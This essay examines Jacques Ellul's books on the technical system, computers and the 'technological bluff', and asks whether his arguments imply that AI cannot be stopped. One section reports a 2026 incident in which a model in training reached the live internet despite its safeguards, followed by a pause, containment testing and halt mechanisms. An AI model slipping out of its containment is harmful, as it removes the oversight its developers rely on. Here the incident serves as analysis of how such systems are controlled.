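# Jacques Ellul on the technical system, the computer and the technological bluff (1977–1988)

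## The two books and what Ellul means by a technical system

Jacques Ellul's *Le système technicien* (1977) and *Le bluff technologique* (1988) are works of sociology about the methods modern societies use to get things done, from assembly lines and air traffic control to advertising and public administration. In the first book, Ellul argued that these methods had grown together into one system, so that nobody can change one without changing others. In the second, he examined how politicians, the media and experts talk about these methods. Joachim Neugroschel translated the first as *The Technological System* (1980), and Geoffrey Bromiley translated the second as *The Technological Bluff* (1990).

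Ellul (1912–1994) spent almost all his career in Bordeaux, where he taught the history and sociology of institutions. He took part in the French Resistance, wrote theology as a lay member of the Reformed Church, and published more than sixty books.

Both works continue *La technique ou l'enjeu du siècle* (1954), roughly "Technique, or the stake of the century". In the foreword to *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul recalls that he wrote the earlier book in 1950 and wanted to call it "The Technical Society". A publisher planning a book of that name refused him the title, but never finished his own book. Two other publishers had rejected the manuscript because they could not tell what it was about. French readers labelled the book reactionary. Ellul thought this absurd, since opposing technique made as little sense to him as opposing an avalanche. Americans took the book more seriously. In *Technique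 and Control*, the sociologist Elwell (2026) traces the English edition to the novelist Aldous Huxley, who recommended the book to an American research centre. Knopf published John Wilkinson's translation in 1964 as *The Technological Society*.

### Technique and technology

Ellul defines technique as all the methods that people have worked out rationally for the sake of efficiency, in every field. In *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) speaks of the "absolutely most efficient means at a given moment". Technique includes machines, but also speed reading and ways of training athletes or organising an office. The term does not cover everything people do, because it requires the pursuit of efficiency. A potter who works as his father did performs what Ellul calls a technical operation, and such operations are as old as humanity. The technical phenomenon begins when people consciously compare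 methods and keep the one that performs best. Ellul says this habit became a feature of a whole civilisation in the West, from the eighteenth century onwards.

In French, *la technique* means the methods, and *la technologie* means the study of them or discourse about them. English mostly uses "technology" for both, as Neugroschel noted, and he translated Ellul's *technique* as "technology". Bromiley kept the two words apart, as Wilkinson had mostly done in 1964 except in the title. The 1980 and 1990 translations therefore use different names for the same concept, and the "technological system" of the earlier book is the technical system.

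Ellul called it "strictly ridiculous" to speak of space technologies when one means rockets and orbital stations, though he admitted that his protest was useless. He needed the strict sense of "technology" for his title because the bluff he had in mind lies in the discourse. He was not accusing engineers of building things that fail.

### The book he could not finish

The second book replaced a sequel that Ellul had promised in a postscript to the 1977 volume. The sequel was to cover the dysfunctions of the system: the damage it does, the inadequacy of the remedies on offer (Marx's in particular), and the chance that people might use computers to correct its course. He started work in 1978, but computing changed so fast that he was, as he put it eight years later, "always two years behind", and he gave up after writing some two hundred pages. In 1977 he had also believed that computers were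 already powerful and fast enough, and had wrongly predicted that their development would level off.

He then planned a broader work on how modern society receives technique, and spent seven years gathering material. He had nearly finished the first part when Jean Chesneaux published *De la modernité* (1984), which covered almost exactly what he had planned for the second. At the end of that year a French encyclopaedia devoted a thousand pages to the subject of the first part, with documentation he judged ten times better than his own. This left him with the talk about technique as his subject. He signed the foreword in October 1986.

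### From separate techniques to a system

Looking back on the early 1950s, Ellul described techniques as multiplying in every area of life, but in an "anarchic" way. Each field improved its own methods and had little to do with its neighbours. Anyone who wanted to connect two fields could think only of setting up an institution with fixed procedures, and Ellul thought such rigid links kept the fields from developing in response to one another.

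This changed when machines and methods, besides doing their own tasks, began to send out data about what they were doing and take in data from the techniques around them. Ellul says there was a system once people everywhere began to act on those data. Computers did the most to speed up the exchange. The information he has in mind is the constant flow of small operational facts from one sector to another, rather than scientific news. He claims that ninety per cent of it comes from techniques at work and lets other sectors improve or adjust, but he does not say where the figure comes from.

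Ellul takes from Georges Seurat a comparison of factories that shows the difference on a small scale. In the old plant, groups of machines stood in separate workshops with stocks of material between them, so a breakdown in one workshop did not affect the next. In the new plant, material flows continuously along a line of very large machines, each performing one stage, and information from every stage often goes to a single control room. The new plant is far more productive, but it cannot absorb a fault as the old one could.

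Ellul draws on the American sociologist Talcott Parsons for his general idea of a system. In a system, a change in any element affects the whole, and a change in the whole affects every element. The elements combine more readily with one another than with anything outside. They also keep altering one another, unlike the parts of an engine, which repeat the same action. Ellul's example is the mechanisation of office work. He argues that the machines tie the office to other techniques and that officials soon arrange their work around the equipment, whereas the usual view is that an administration acquires some machines and otherwise stays the same.

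Ellul rejects the names then in fashion for a society in which this has happened. "Post-industrial", the term of the American sociologist Daniel Bell, means only that a stage is over. Ellul asks whether Bell would describe the politics of the seventeenth century as "postfeudal". The traits that Bell lists, such as a service economy and the predominance of specialists, also all depend on technique. Ellul rejects "consumer society" too, because people in such a society work and produce at least as much as they consume. Their consumption also depends on technique, since advertising, which is a set of techniques, stimulates their buying, techniques of mass production make it possible, and most of what they buy is technical objects. In Ellul's view, each name describes something real, and technique is the factor common to them all.

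That conclusion depends a good deal on how broadly Ellul defines technique. If organisation, advertising and administration all count as technique, then technique is bound to appear behind every trait of a modern society. Ellul criticised Max Weber for the same problem, complaining in a footnote that Weber gave the term so wide a meaning that it was almost useless to sociologists. Ellul's more specific claim, that techniques now adjust to one another through information, avoids this problem because one can check whether the techniques in two sectors do so.

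Ellul thinks the technical system exists inside society and depends on it, much as a machine runs on natural materials without turning nature into a machine. He does not think that society has itself become a machine, as the American historian Lewis Mumford feared with his idea of the "megamachine". Society, he writes, is full of short circuits, jams and large areas that technique has not reached. In 1977 he considered the system itself incomplete.

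### The features of the system

The system consists of subsystems, large technical ensembles such as the rail, postal, telephone and air networks, the electricity supply, the city and military defence. People adapted each one step by step, without a long-term plan, as it grew and came to depend on the others. By the 1970s, Ellul thought, attempts to redesign a subsystem from scratch were succeeding less and less, because it had to fit conditions set by the others. He adds that a fault within one subsystem, or between two, blocks the whole system. This must be too strong, since his own description of a society full of short circuits implies that the system keeps working despite them every day.

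He also holds that the system as a whole is flexible even where its parts are rigid. The better people fit in, the less anyone has to coerce them, so they may listen to what they like, dress as they like and hold any religious beliefs, as long as nothing they do challenges the system. He applied the same reasoning to the French debate of the time about giving more power to the regions. He thought regional administration suited technical growth better than the old centralism, so the reform would only seem to increase autonomy, and the referendum on it had no importance at all.

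If central control is the system at work, and local independence is the system being flexible, then no arrangement of government could count as evidence against the thesis. But Ellul also says that when a local culture and the demands of technique really collide, the local culture disappears, and he gives war as his example. A sceptic could check this claim, because a culture that kept its ways through such a collision would be evidence that he was wrong.

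The third feature, which he calls "utterly essential", is compensation. When techniques do harm, people relieve it with further techniques and leave its source unchanged. Ellul thinks the system lacks feedback, which would correct the harm at its source. His main example of compensation is the social services. As technical change makes work more complex and demanding, many young people, old people and people of limited abilities can no longer keep up and end up on the margins. The state then sets up a social service with its own methods of prevention, adaptation and readjustment.

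When a fifty-year-old machinist's skill loses its value, for example, a caseworker may assess him, find him a retraining course and arrange an allowance for the meantime. Ellul would not deny that the machinist is better off, since he grants that such techniques can give people "a pleasant and livable life". But the caseworker has no control over the pace of change that made the skill worthless, and the machinist's new skill may be worthless in ten years too. Society has also acquired another technical service, with its own staff and procedures. Ellul sees television, travel and gadgets in the same way, as compensation for a colourless routine.

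Only part of what social services treat is damage from technique, so the example proves less than Ellul wants. Old age and incapacity existed before any technical system, and social services also do work that families once did. A deeper difficulty is what more Ellul wants if people can develop all their potential through techniques. He calls this "a tough question to answer" and replies mostly with contrasts, such as the one between a child playing with bits of wood and an adult playing with a complicated apparatus.

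The last characteristic is constant expansion. The system cannot settle at a fixed size, because every disturbance leads to new techniques and forms of organisation. Ellul compares it to a weighted doll that rights itself after each push, but in a different place. In a passage that Elwell quotes at length, Ellul explains that expansion starts from what already exists. Technicians have materials, methods and skills to hand, see that a procedure from one field would work in another, and try it. The solution raises new problems that call for more technical solutions, and this process can continue without anyone having a goal.

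### A system without people

This account leaves out the people who invent, choose and run the techniques. Ellul forcefully raises the objection himself, writing that nobody has ever seen a technical system, only men and women using instruments. The French Marxist philosopher Henri Lefebvre added that the instruments serve quite different ends and have no relation to one another. Ellul concedes the "full accuracy" of the point about people but keeps his account. He explains that when he writes that technique "wants" or "does not admit" something, he means the judgments of technicians who have thoroughly absorbed its standards.

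Ellul defends his account by comparing it with Weber's description of bureaucracy as a system of rules, ranks and jurisdictions. Weber's critics replied that a real office contains none of his laws, only clerks with their rivalries and initiatives. Ellul answers that an observer cannot make sense of those rivalries without knowing the rules within which the clerks manoeuvre. A law lays down the civil service examination and a jury marks it, whether a candidate dreads it or welcomes it. He adds that Marx treated the classical economists in the same way, accepting their analysis, which left human beings out, and then asking what happened when they were put back. Ellul says that his account of technique leaves room for individual choices and rejects only the idea that everything can be reduced to them.

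This is sound as a defence of a method, since chemists and economists simplify too. But as Ellul himself says, they are supposed to restore what they left out and see how much the result changes, and he had reserved the system's dysfunctions for a sequel that he abandoned. He is also inconsistent about whether he is building a model. In the introduction he says he will construct a model as well as describe a reality, but in the first chapter he denies that he is constructing one. A model may leave people out for convenience, but anyone who claims that the system really exists has to show that it holds together with people in it.

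Lovasz (2023), in *Niklas Luhmann and Jacques Ellul on the Autonomy of Technology*, offers a way around the difficulty. The German sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw modern society as a set of systems, such as law and the economy, each of which reproduces itself and handles only what it can express in its own terms. Luhmann never counted technique among them. Lovasz proposes to add it, drawing on Ellul, and follows another of Luhmann's readers in giving it its own test, whether a thing works or fails. He discards Ellul's pessimism and humanist value judgments. He also separates two claims that Ellul runs together, that technique follows its own logic and that it overrides every other system. On the more moderate view, which accepts only the first claim, technique puts pressure on law, science and education, but they respond in their own terms. Lovasz mentions a case that suits this view, the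 treaties against poison gas and landmines, which most states have respected.

Lovasz responds to the charge of abstraction by arguing that Ellul's system is best understood as a tendency towards closure, however far it has progressed at a given moment. This reading fits the text, because Ellul writes in one chapter that the system is not closed and in the next that it tends towards closure. But if nobody has to measure the tendency's progress, the claim that it exists cannot be refuted, and it does not show how tightly techniques are connected now.

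Elwell is less impressed by the later books and thinks they mostly "rehash" the earlier work. Yet in the ninth chapter of *Technique and Control* he accepts the interlocking system and disagrees with Ellul only about what drives it. He thinks Ellul pays too little attention to the physical environment. Societies have always had to draw energy and materials from their surroundings, and as populations grew and resources ran short, people had to find more intensive methods. This explanation gives technical growth a motive that reaches back to prehistory, which Ellul's account of a self-propelling system does not.

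Elwell also gives more weight to the organisations that pay for techniques and to the elites who run them, and the history of computing supports him. Ellul remarks that the computer appeared exactly when organisations could no longer cope with the quantity and speed of what they had to manage, as though the need had produced it. Elwell traces it to military demand. The Allied armies of the Second World War wanted accurate ballistic calculations for their artillery, which led to the American machine ENIAC, and the US Department of Defense later built the network from which the internet grew. On this account, the devices that joined techniques into a system existed because particular institutions wanted them and had the money. Elwell adds that American corporate elites have promoted computing and space exploration while holding back work on health care and climate change, so which techniques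 expand depends partly on who stands to gain.

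## The computer as the link between subsystems, and whether the system can be controlled

In the fourth chapter of *The Technological System*, Ellul argues that computers mainly connect large technical ensembles to one another. He thought that people who judged a single computer by its speed or memory missed this, and compared them to visitors gawking at a fairground attraction.

Ellul thought these ensembles had outgrown human organisation. "No man, no human group, no constitution" had managed to adjust them to one another through a constant exchange of data. A single computer could not do it either. It would take many computers, working together wherever one subsystem meets another, and these would form a further subsystem that connects the rest. He likened them to a nervous system, but only in function, and thought it "perfectly stupid" to compare the number of brain cells with the number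 of storage elements.

One of Ellul's examples was air traffic, where he thought the constant contact between each aircraft and many control centres on the ground was more important than the booking of seats, which everyone mentions. For public administration he relied on the French scholar Lucien Sfez. Each ministry used to pay its own staff, but in future a single machine in a separate agency would pay them all. Ministries that had competed and guarded their secrets would have to combine their files to make serious use of computers. Senior officials could no longer rely on rank alone, since they would have to discuss their decisions with the programmers.

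Ellul concludes that people and computers are not rivals, because nobody had ever done the computer's work of connecting subsystems. That is true of tracking thousands of flights at once, but less true of the ministries, where payroll clerks did the work that a single computer would take over. In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul himself writes that machines in banks and insurance companies now do what people once did. So his claim holds at most for the links between subsystems, and even there dispatchers and liaison staff had long done some of the work.

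In 1977 Ellul thought computers had only begun to link the subsystems. Most of the computers he knew of were underused, and he agreed with critics that computers were useless if people went on using them only as calculating machines. He considered the system "not complete as yet", though computers had made its completion possible.

### Do computers need mathematics?

Ellul also wrote that computers can handle, and therefore link, only technical data, because everything else is too vague to put in mathematical form. Before a computer can be useful in an activity, people have to restate that activity as defined goals and quantities, which makes it part of the technical system.

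Language models, AI systems that read and write ordinary prose, break this rule. Someone can give a model a rambling letter of complaint and ask what the writer wants, without first defining a complaint mathematically. A defender of Ellul could reply that the model starts by turning the words into numbers, but on that reading the rule excludes nothing that people can write down. Ellul meant it to exclude a great deal, including most of culture.

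This failure may help Ellul's larger thesis. Two offices that wanted to connect their computers used to need a common format, and he expected that officials would have to rethink their work to suit the machines. A language model can read a doctor's letter and fill in an insurer's form even if the doctor has never seen the form. Models can therefore link areas that Ellul thought too vague for computers. They may also make the links looser, because the insurer can redesign its form without the doctor having to change anything. If so, more techniques would be connected than he expected, but each would be easier to change alone.

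### Why he did not expect computers to spread power

Some writers of the 1970s hoped that computers would decentralise power, since citizens with access to the data banks could argue with their government on better terms. Others feared that whoever ran the data banks would have a decisive advantage. Ellul first treats the question as insoluble, but then argues that computers might have helped individuals if they had appeared in a desert, with no society around them. But they arrived in countries where governments were already centralising and technicians already held power. He thinks that a new technique fills a gap in the existing system, and that this gap determines its use in advance. In his view, talk of the democratic computer only reassures people while others install the machines.

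Ellul also doubts that the law can help. The American scholar Alan Westin had analysed in *Privacy and Freedom* (1967) how a central computer could bring together the records that separate offices keep on a person, such as offences, operations and bank transactions. Ellul responds to proposals for legal protection by arguing that an honest and democratic government does not need such laws, and any other government will get round them.

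Most governments fall somewhere between the two. A ministry may want the data and still obey a court. France provided a counterexample around the time Ellul was writing. In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed a government plan, SAFARI, to link administrative files through one number for each person. The government gave way after protests, and in January 1978 France adopted a data protection law with a commission to enforce it. French offices have since linked many files, so Ellul was right about the trend, but the protests and the law did restrain the government.

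By the time of the second book, small computers had reached homes and shops. Bruno Lussato, who called the big machines "the large cauldron" and the small ones "the small cauldron", hoped the small ones would revive villages and make city districts more independent. Ellul replied that the small computers serve the big ones. He preferred M. Ader's more cautious account and thought banks were a good example, since branches do more of their own work while a national system centralises the accounts, which keeps control at the centre.

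Ellul thought the same thing had happened to French local radio. Once independent stations became legal, they needed advertising to survive, and stations broadcasting rock music and sports news drew the audiences that advertisers wanted. Most of the cultural stations closed or copied them. But money shaped this outcome at least as much as technique did, which supports Elwell's complaint that Ellul neglects the people who pay.

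### Feedback and autonomy

If computers join techniques into a system, they might also help people to correct it. Ellul took this possibility seriously in 1977, since he thought the system lacked feedback. He says builders had put up the same economical housing for twenty years, although its social and psychological effects were disastrous. To stop, they would have had to reopen a mass of connected decisions. He adds that once people launch an operation they have to push it to its end, and cites the supersonic airliner Concorde. This claim is too strong, since the US Congress cut off funding for Concorde's American rival in 1971, before any had flown.

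Ellul attributes the lack of feedback to the kind of information the system uses. Technicians receive data about the techniques themselves, such as speed or cost, but the damage appears in people's lives or in nature, and much of it is hard to measure. Even when someone records it, the information still has to reach the point where the process begins. Computers could store much of this information and carry it back, but people would have to notice the effects, judge which ones matter and write the programs.

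Feedback of this kind conflicts with autonomy, Ellul's thesis that technique develops by its own rules and is not subject to outside judgment or restraint. Anyone who halts a technique because of its effects on people is judging it from outside. Ellul calls this human mediation "perfectly unacceptable" from the standpoint of autonomy, yet he also says that people must find a way to bring it about. In 1977, then, he must have seen autonomy as a description of how technique was developing, which people might still change, rather than as a law of nature.

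Ellul's evidence that technique accepts no restraint is mixed. He quotes the Soviet space official Leonid Sedov, who declared in 1963 that no force could stop space research, and says the remark applies to all technique. But the remark mainly shows what men in charge of space research believed. In the same chapter, Ellul mentions the scientists around the biologist Paul Berg, who in 1974 asked their colleagues to halt certain genetic experiments, and the conference at Asilomar in California the following year. The researchers halted the experiments and later resumed them under safety rules. Ellul does not explain how they could do this if technique accepts no restraint.

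### The revisions of 1988

In the second book, Ellul explains that his forecast about computing power failed because physicists and mathematicians needed far more powerful machines than managers did. He also gives the computer a smaller place, saying that space technology, lasers and genetic engineering now rival it and that none of them alters the system. The computer "simply confirms it", he writes, while developing it and making it more complex. He compares this to the railway, where fast and slow trains run on the same network with the same signals.

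Ellul's most important revision is that he gave up hope of controlling the technical system. In the chapter "Double Feedback", he recalls hoping that during the 1970s people would use computers to find the source of malfunctions, leaving governments to decide what to do about them. Politicians would have had to see technique as the central problem, and computer scientists would have had to take on an enormous and unprofitable task. Neither group did. The French socialists were busy with nationalisation, and the computer scientists went on offering services, from theatre bookings to rocket guidance. "I think that the game is lost", Ellul writes, adding that the technical system "has definitively escaped from control by the human will".

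The American magazine Chronicles quoted these lines in a review that commended the book for its pessimism and largely shared it. But in the next paragraph, Ellul says that feedback has appeared without anyone planning it. He uses the word more broadly than before, for any effect that acts back on its cause, whether it speeds the process up or slows it down. Politics and science speed technique up, because governments fund research in the hope of growth and scientists keep needing better equipment. The economy slows it down, because research costs were rising faster than economies were growing and governments had to choose what to fund. The United States cut NASA's budget in 1983, and no country could give every hospital every new machine and still pay for enough beds. Ellul did not know which force would prove stronger.

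Ellul declares the game lost and describes a brake on the system within two pages. These claims are consistent if he means that people have lost the chance to steer the system, since it may still stop without anyone steering it.

### From "the game is lost" to "AI cannot be stopped"

To get from these passages to the claim that AI cannot be stopped, one needs an argument roughly like this:

1. Techniques form a system, so nobody can change one of them alone.
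2. The system accepts no outside judgment or restraint.
3. Only feedback could have redirected it, and the time for building that feedback has passed.
4. AI is one of the techniques in the system.
5. Therefore nobody can stop AI.

The fourth step is the safest, since AI runs on computers and Ellul defines technique broadly enough to include almost anything that does. The first step is more limited than it seems, because Ellul claims only that changing one technique affects many others, which makes stopping disruptive but not impossible. Stopping will become more disruptive as more offices use AI to connect their work, so this interdependence is probably the best reason his books give for expecting AI to be hard to stop.

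The second step is about the judgments of technicians, who can change their minds, as Berg and his colleagues did. The third is Ellul's opinion on whether the system could be steered in the mid-1980s.

Even if all four premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. Ellul says that people have lost control of the system as a whole, and the system could keep growing even if people halted one technique. In a footnote on the first page of the book's preliminary thesis, he urges readers to heed a scientist's call for limits and a moratorium on genetic engineering. He counted genetic engineering among the four techniques that dominated society, so he seems to have believed that people could halt even a dominant technique without controlling the whole system.

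Ellul says he wrote in 1954 to warn people early enough for them to react and master technique, and he describes himself as a watchman to whom nobody listened. In the foreword to the second book, he adds that there had been another chance more recently, when new techniques could have served decentralisation and given people more free time if a socialism in the tradition of Proudhon and Bakunin had come to power with them. He had thought this would be possible for a few years at most. He writes that those years have passed and that it is "now too late to change the course of technique".

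Near the end of the book, however, Ellul attacks people who call the technical society inevitable and say that schools must therefore prepare the young for it. He writes that this society "is not inevitable". It becomes so because people believe it is and because their education leaves them unable to live in any other. On this view, saying that AI cannot be stopped helps make it true. Patrick Chastenet, a political scientist who published a book of interviews with Ellul, drew on him in 2026 to oppose talk of AI as inevitable. The text supports this use of Ellul better than it supports using him to argue that AI is inevitable, though his own "too late" is open to the same criticism.

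Critics who call Ellul a determinist can find much in his work to support them. He names Cornelius Castoriadis and André Gorz among those who had opposed his views, especially on the autonomy of technique, and on the last pages he writes that "we are radically determined". But he immediately adds, "Yet not really". He argues that the system keeps growing, and he knows of no growth that has not ended in imbalance and rupture. He also thinks the bluff contradicts itself and leaves gaps. People who know how little room they have can use small "cracks of freedom", which those who think they are already free will miss. He is therefore a determinist about what happens while people believe they are in charge. But he never says how much freedom would count against his claim that technique is autonomous, so his critics cannot know what evidence he would have accepted.

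### Two cases from 2026

On 20 September 2026 a model that the American AI company OpenAI was training got access to the live internet, which its safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI stopped the training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models and any use of them with tools. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported that the pause would last until the company had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had carried out further simulated attacks on the system. The pause ended on 1 October.

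While the pause was still on, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, in which its staff wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, of 18 November, describes the safeguards now in place. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to continually test the containment. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

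The pause disproves the literal claim that AI cannot be stopped, since one company stopped its most advanced work for eleven days because people there decided to. It was feedback in Ellul's first sense if the source of the trouble was a badly protected training process, which OpenAI went back to and changed. But if the source was the effort to build ever more capable models, the new barriers and monitors are compensation, because they let that effort continue. Ellul would surely have chosen the second description, noting that the conditions for resuming were all technical and that none concerned what the models would do to society. Still, his distinction is less firm than he suggests, since almost any correction becomes compensation if one traces the source far enough back.

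In the second case, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed on 30 November to limit how far AI may surpass people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, laboratories would agree on the limits, and safeguards would have to be in place before each step up. These limits would apply to the ability of the models, whereas the pause dealt with a fault in their surroundings. The reason for them also comes from outside technique, since Altman and Brockman appeal to individual freedom and humanity's control over its own future in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. If laboratories kept to such limits when it cost them money, this would be feedback in Ellul's sense and strong evidence against the autonomy of technique.

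The limits are so far only a proposal, and parts of it fit Ellul's account rather well. Altman and Brockman also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", so they expect the limits to rise as safeguards improve. The suggested measure is technical too. Stanciuc (2026) reported a week earlier, in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, that Jakub Pachocki wants laboratories to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between at each step, so a lower figure means a better model. Perplexity is a clear case of what Ellul called the system's data on itself. A laboratory could report it exactly without learning whether the model was putting people out of work or making them easier to manipulate.

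Elsewhere OpenAI has promised to argue for international ways of deciding "when and how development should slow or stop", so it evidently thinks stopping is possible. But such a decision would be feedback in Ellul's full 1977 sense only if someone could stop a model because of its effects on the people who used it, even if it worked exactly as its makers intended.

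## The technological bluff: how techniques are talked about

By the time he wrote *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul thought people had lost the chance to steer technique. He argued that so few of them objected because politicians, journalists, advertisers and experts talked about techniques in a way that wore down people's old doubts.

Ellul argues that the people who talk about techniques multiply the real possibilities "a hundredfold" and hide the costs and risks. They also assume from the start that technique is the only solution to collective problems, such as unemployment and pollution, and to private ones, such as health and even the meaning of life. Their listeners end up unable to imagine any other answer. Ellul expected the title *The Technological Bluff* to annoy readers, since technique seems to be the one field in which nobody can bluff. He accepts that engineers said people would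 walk on the moon and that people soon did.

Ellul's most extreme example is the American economist Julian Simon, who argued in *The Ultimate Resource* (1981) that natural resources have no limits. Copper had been getting cheaper since 1800, so Simon concluded that it would continue to become more abundant. He also argued that a larger population would include more inventors, who would deal with any shortage. Ellul objects that Simon never considers whether an invention might do harm, and cites dynamite and Molotov cocktails as examples. He also mocks Simon's idea that mining on the moon could begin by 1990.

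Simon did better with copper. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals, including copper, would cost less in 1990 after inflation, and he won. Ellul would have objected to Simon even if every promise had come true, because Simon treated invention as the answer to everything and ignored the harm it might do. Bluff differs in this way from hype, which consists of promises that fail. Still, the difference is less clear than Ellul suggests. Anyone who multiplies possibilities a hundredfold will make promises that fail, and much of the book consists of examples of this.

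Ellul does not accuse these speakers of lying either. He writes of the hope that small computers would decentralise power that "there is no intention to deceive". "Bluff" is an odd word for this, since someone who bluffs usually knows the truth, and most of Ellul's bluffers believe what they say. He thinks educated people are the most easily taken in, and names scientists, journalists, artists and clergy among the "fascinated". He says that in the 1980s ordinary people bought Japanese goods without another thought, while the fascinated studied Japan as a model for France.

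The bluff also differs from propaganda, on which Ellul had written an earlier book. Elwell's *Effects on the Individual and Democracy*, a chapter of *Technique and Control*, summarises Ellul's view of propaganda as a technique for manipulating thought and behaviour, which stirs up hatred and makes opinions resistant to new facts. Somebody has to organise propaganda, whereas Ellul says that nobody planned the overall effect of the bluff, although some officials and experts do promote techniques deliberately. He compares this effect to an army going round an obstacle. People had once argued about how to adapt society to machines, or machines to people, but by the 1980s useful and entertaining techniques had entered daily life from so many directions that there was little left to argue with. Ellul considered this "great innovation" far more important than the laser. The review in Chronicles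 misses the distinction from propaganda when it describes the bluff as something the state does to its citizens to make them uniform and ignorant.

### Challenge, stake and wager

Ellul noticed that people in France were describing almost everything as a challenge, a stake or a wager. Immigration was a challenge, independence from the United States was a stake, and the space shuttle was a wager. He thinks these words flatter whoever uses them. Taking up a challenge shows courage, and making a wager shows that one knows the risks and is free to take them. Speaking of stakes suggests that one sees clearly what there is to win or lose, though it also turns the matter into a game.

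He argues that nearly all these challenges come from technique and that nobody is free to decline them. When railways and cars appeared, people who preferred horses could go on riding. But a firm that buys a computer has to adapt its offices, staff and distribution to it or face disorder. So when a minister says that France must take up the challenge of computing, he presents something he considers unavoidable as a bold decision. In *Gambling with Creation*, a favourable review of the 1990 translation, Dietrich considers the promise of greater freedom the essential bluff.

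Ellul adds that people combine the words "challenge", "stake" and "wager" without noticing that they do not fit together. They may say that the challenge is to bring new techniques smoothly into society, that the stake is the balance between rich and poor countries, and that the wager is that law will solve all these problems. Some bet that politics will control technique, while others bet that technique will let society organise itself. His evidence is a list of phrases from the press, which does not show how common this way of talking was. But readers can easily apply his idea to a new case by asking who could refuse the challenge and what would happen to them.

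### Computers in French schools

In January 1985 the French prime minister, Laurent Fabius, announced a plan called "computers for everyone". It would put 100,000 microcomputers into schools and colleges and set up 11,000 workshops, at a cost of two billion francs. A year later the schools had 120,000 computers, and more than 110,000 teachers had volunteered for training. Officials argued that society would soon be entirely computerised, so children had to be ready.

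Ellul calls this "terrorism in the velvet glove". He uses "terrorism" as French students did around 1968, when they called a professor a terrorist for shaping the minds of students who could not answer back. Parents heard that children who did not learn computing would be unemployable. Ellul would have made the subject optional. He also criticises an official forecast for the year 2005, which described a single future and left out nuclear war, revolt in the Third World, soaring unemployment and financial collapse. The forecast fits his definition of the bluff well, because it left the government no choice but to prepare for the future it described.

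Ellul's own predictions were mixed. He doubted that what people learned about computers in 1990 would still be valid in 2010, which was a good reason not to build a whole education around it. He also argued that few of the children being taught about computers would find work in computing, since it takes only a few people to build and maintain the machines. He overlooked the much larger number who would use computers in other jobs.

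Ellul says that the statistics on unemployment did not convince him, but that the arguments left him in no doubt that computers caused much of it. He reports that the Bank of France cut its workforce by 40 per cent when it computerised. Other evidence in the book suggests a smaller effect. The economist Paul David thought robots would probably replace about 5 per cent of the labour force, and according to a footnote, Europe had the fewest robots and the most unemployment. Ellul had good evidence that computers replaced clerks in particular offices, but not that they caused unemployment nationally.

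### Minitel

*Télématique* is the French word for the merging of computing with telecommunications. The best-known product of this merging was Minitel, a small terminal that the telephone company gave away and people used over the phone line to look up numbers, book seats and exchange messages. By 1985 France had 800,000 terminals and more than a thousand services, which received about eight million calls a month, or about ten per terminal.

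Ellul objected first to the way the government introduced Minitel. It promised a parliamentary debate in 1982 but never held one. That same year Gérard Théry, one of the system's promoters, said that the time for discussion was over and the time for distribution had come. The government also meant Minitel to replace the printed telephone directory, so that nobody could do without it. But printed directories outlived Minitel, which closed in 2012.

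Ellul also thought it was mostly useless. People could already book seats and check train times by telephone, and he believed that only intellectuals, engineers and journalists consulted the data banks. A study by André Vitalis in Nantes found that such a system had not changed relations between officials and the public. Messaging was new, but the system carried some 20,000 pornographic calls a day. Ellul therefore called the computer a gadget, meaning something far too little use to justify the skill and money put into it. He granted that it was indispensable for accounting and some sciences.

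The trouble is that Ellul himself decides what is useful. In the same chapter he dismisses microwave ovens, compact discs and electric car windows. If people buy such things, he replies that the industry created the need. That is sometimes true, but it means no amount of use could convince him that a thing was useful. Dietrich warns that most people will find Ellul's picture of the world too bleak, and here that picture depends heavily on his own tastes.

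Ellul has a better argument about research. People who search a pile of documents for an answer come across other facts that change their question or lead them to a new one. They miss these facts if they type in the question and get the answer straight away. The same loss occurs when a student asks a chatbot instead of reading a book, even if the answer is correct. An enthusiast would leave this loss out because the technique worked as promised.

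### Productivity

In the 1980s, politicians of the left and right said that research would raise productivity, which would bring growth and then jobs. Ellul denies that any of these steps follows automatically. Between 1977 and 1983, he reports, productivity grew by 0.6 per cent a year in the United States, 2.1 in Germany, 3 in France and 3.4 in Japan, although the Americans spent by far the most on research. Ford's German factories produced 20 per cent more than its American ones with the same machinery and methods. He concludes that workers' skill and motivation matter more than new equipment.

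Over the same years, the productivity of American labourers rose by 6 per cent, while that of white-collar workers rose by only 0.8 per cent, though computers were spreading through offices. Ellul also cites Claude Riveline, a French scientist who claimed that computers had never raised the returns from administrative work.

Ellul's comparison between countries is weaker evidence than he thinks. He says himself that Japan grew by buying licences for discoveries made elsewhere, mainly in America. So research did raise productivity, though not always in the country that had paid for it. His point about offices was sounder at the time. In 1987 the American economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, and many economists gave computers much of the credit. Ellul was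 right that the gains had not arrived, but he should not have treated this as good evidence that they would not.

Ellul ends the discussion by saying that real productivity serves only profit. His example is that oil companies neglected solar and wind power because other techniques would earn them more. Yet near the beginning of the book he calls it "a touchingly simplistic view" that profit is the sole aim and capitalists are in command. If companies hold back useful techniques that would earn too little, technique does not develop only by its own rules.

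Recent figures on AI resemble the ones that Ellul collected. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026) cited Census Bureau survey figures showing that a quarter of American businesses used AI. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, November 2026) found that 53 per cent of American employees used it at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it every day. In McKinsey's survey *The state of AI in 2026*, 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, a share that had not risen.

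A manager who assumes that AI will be profitable is going beyond this evidence. But the figures don't rule out future gains, as the history of office computers suggests. Profit is also an imperfect measure of productivity, because competition can force a company to pass its savings on to customers.

### When AI beats the forecasts

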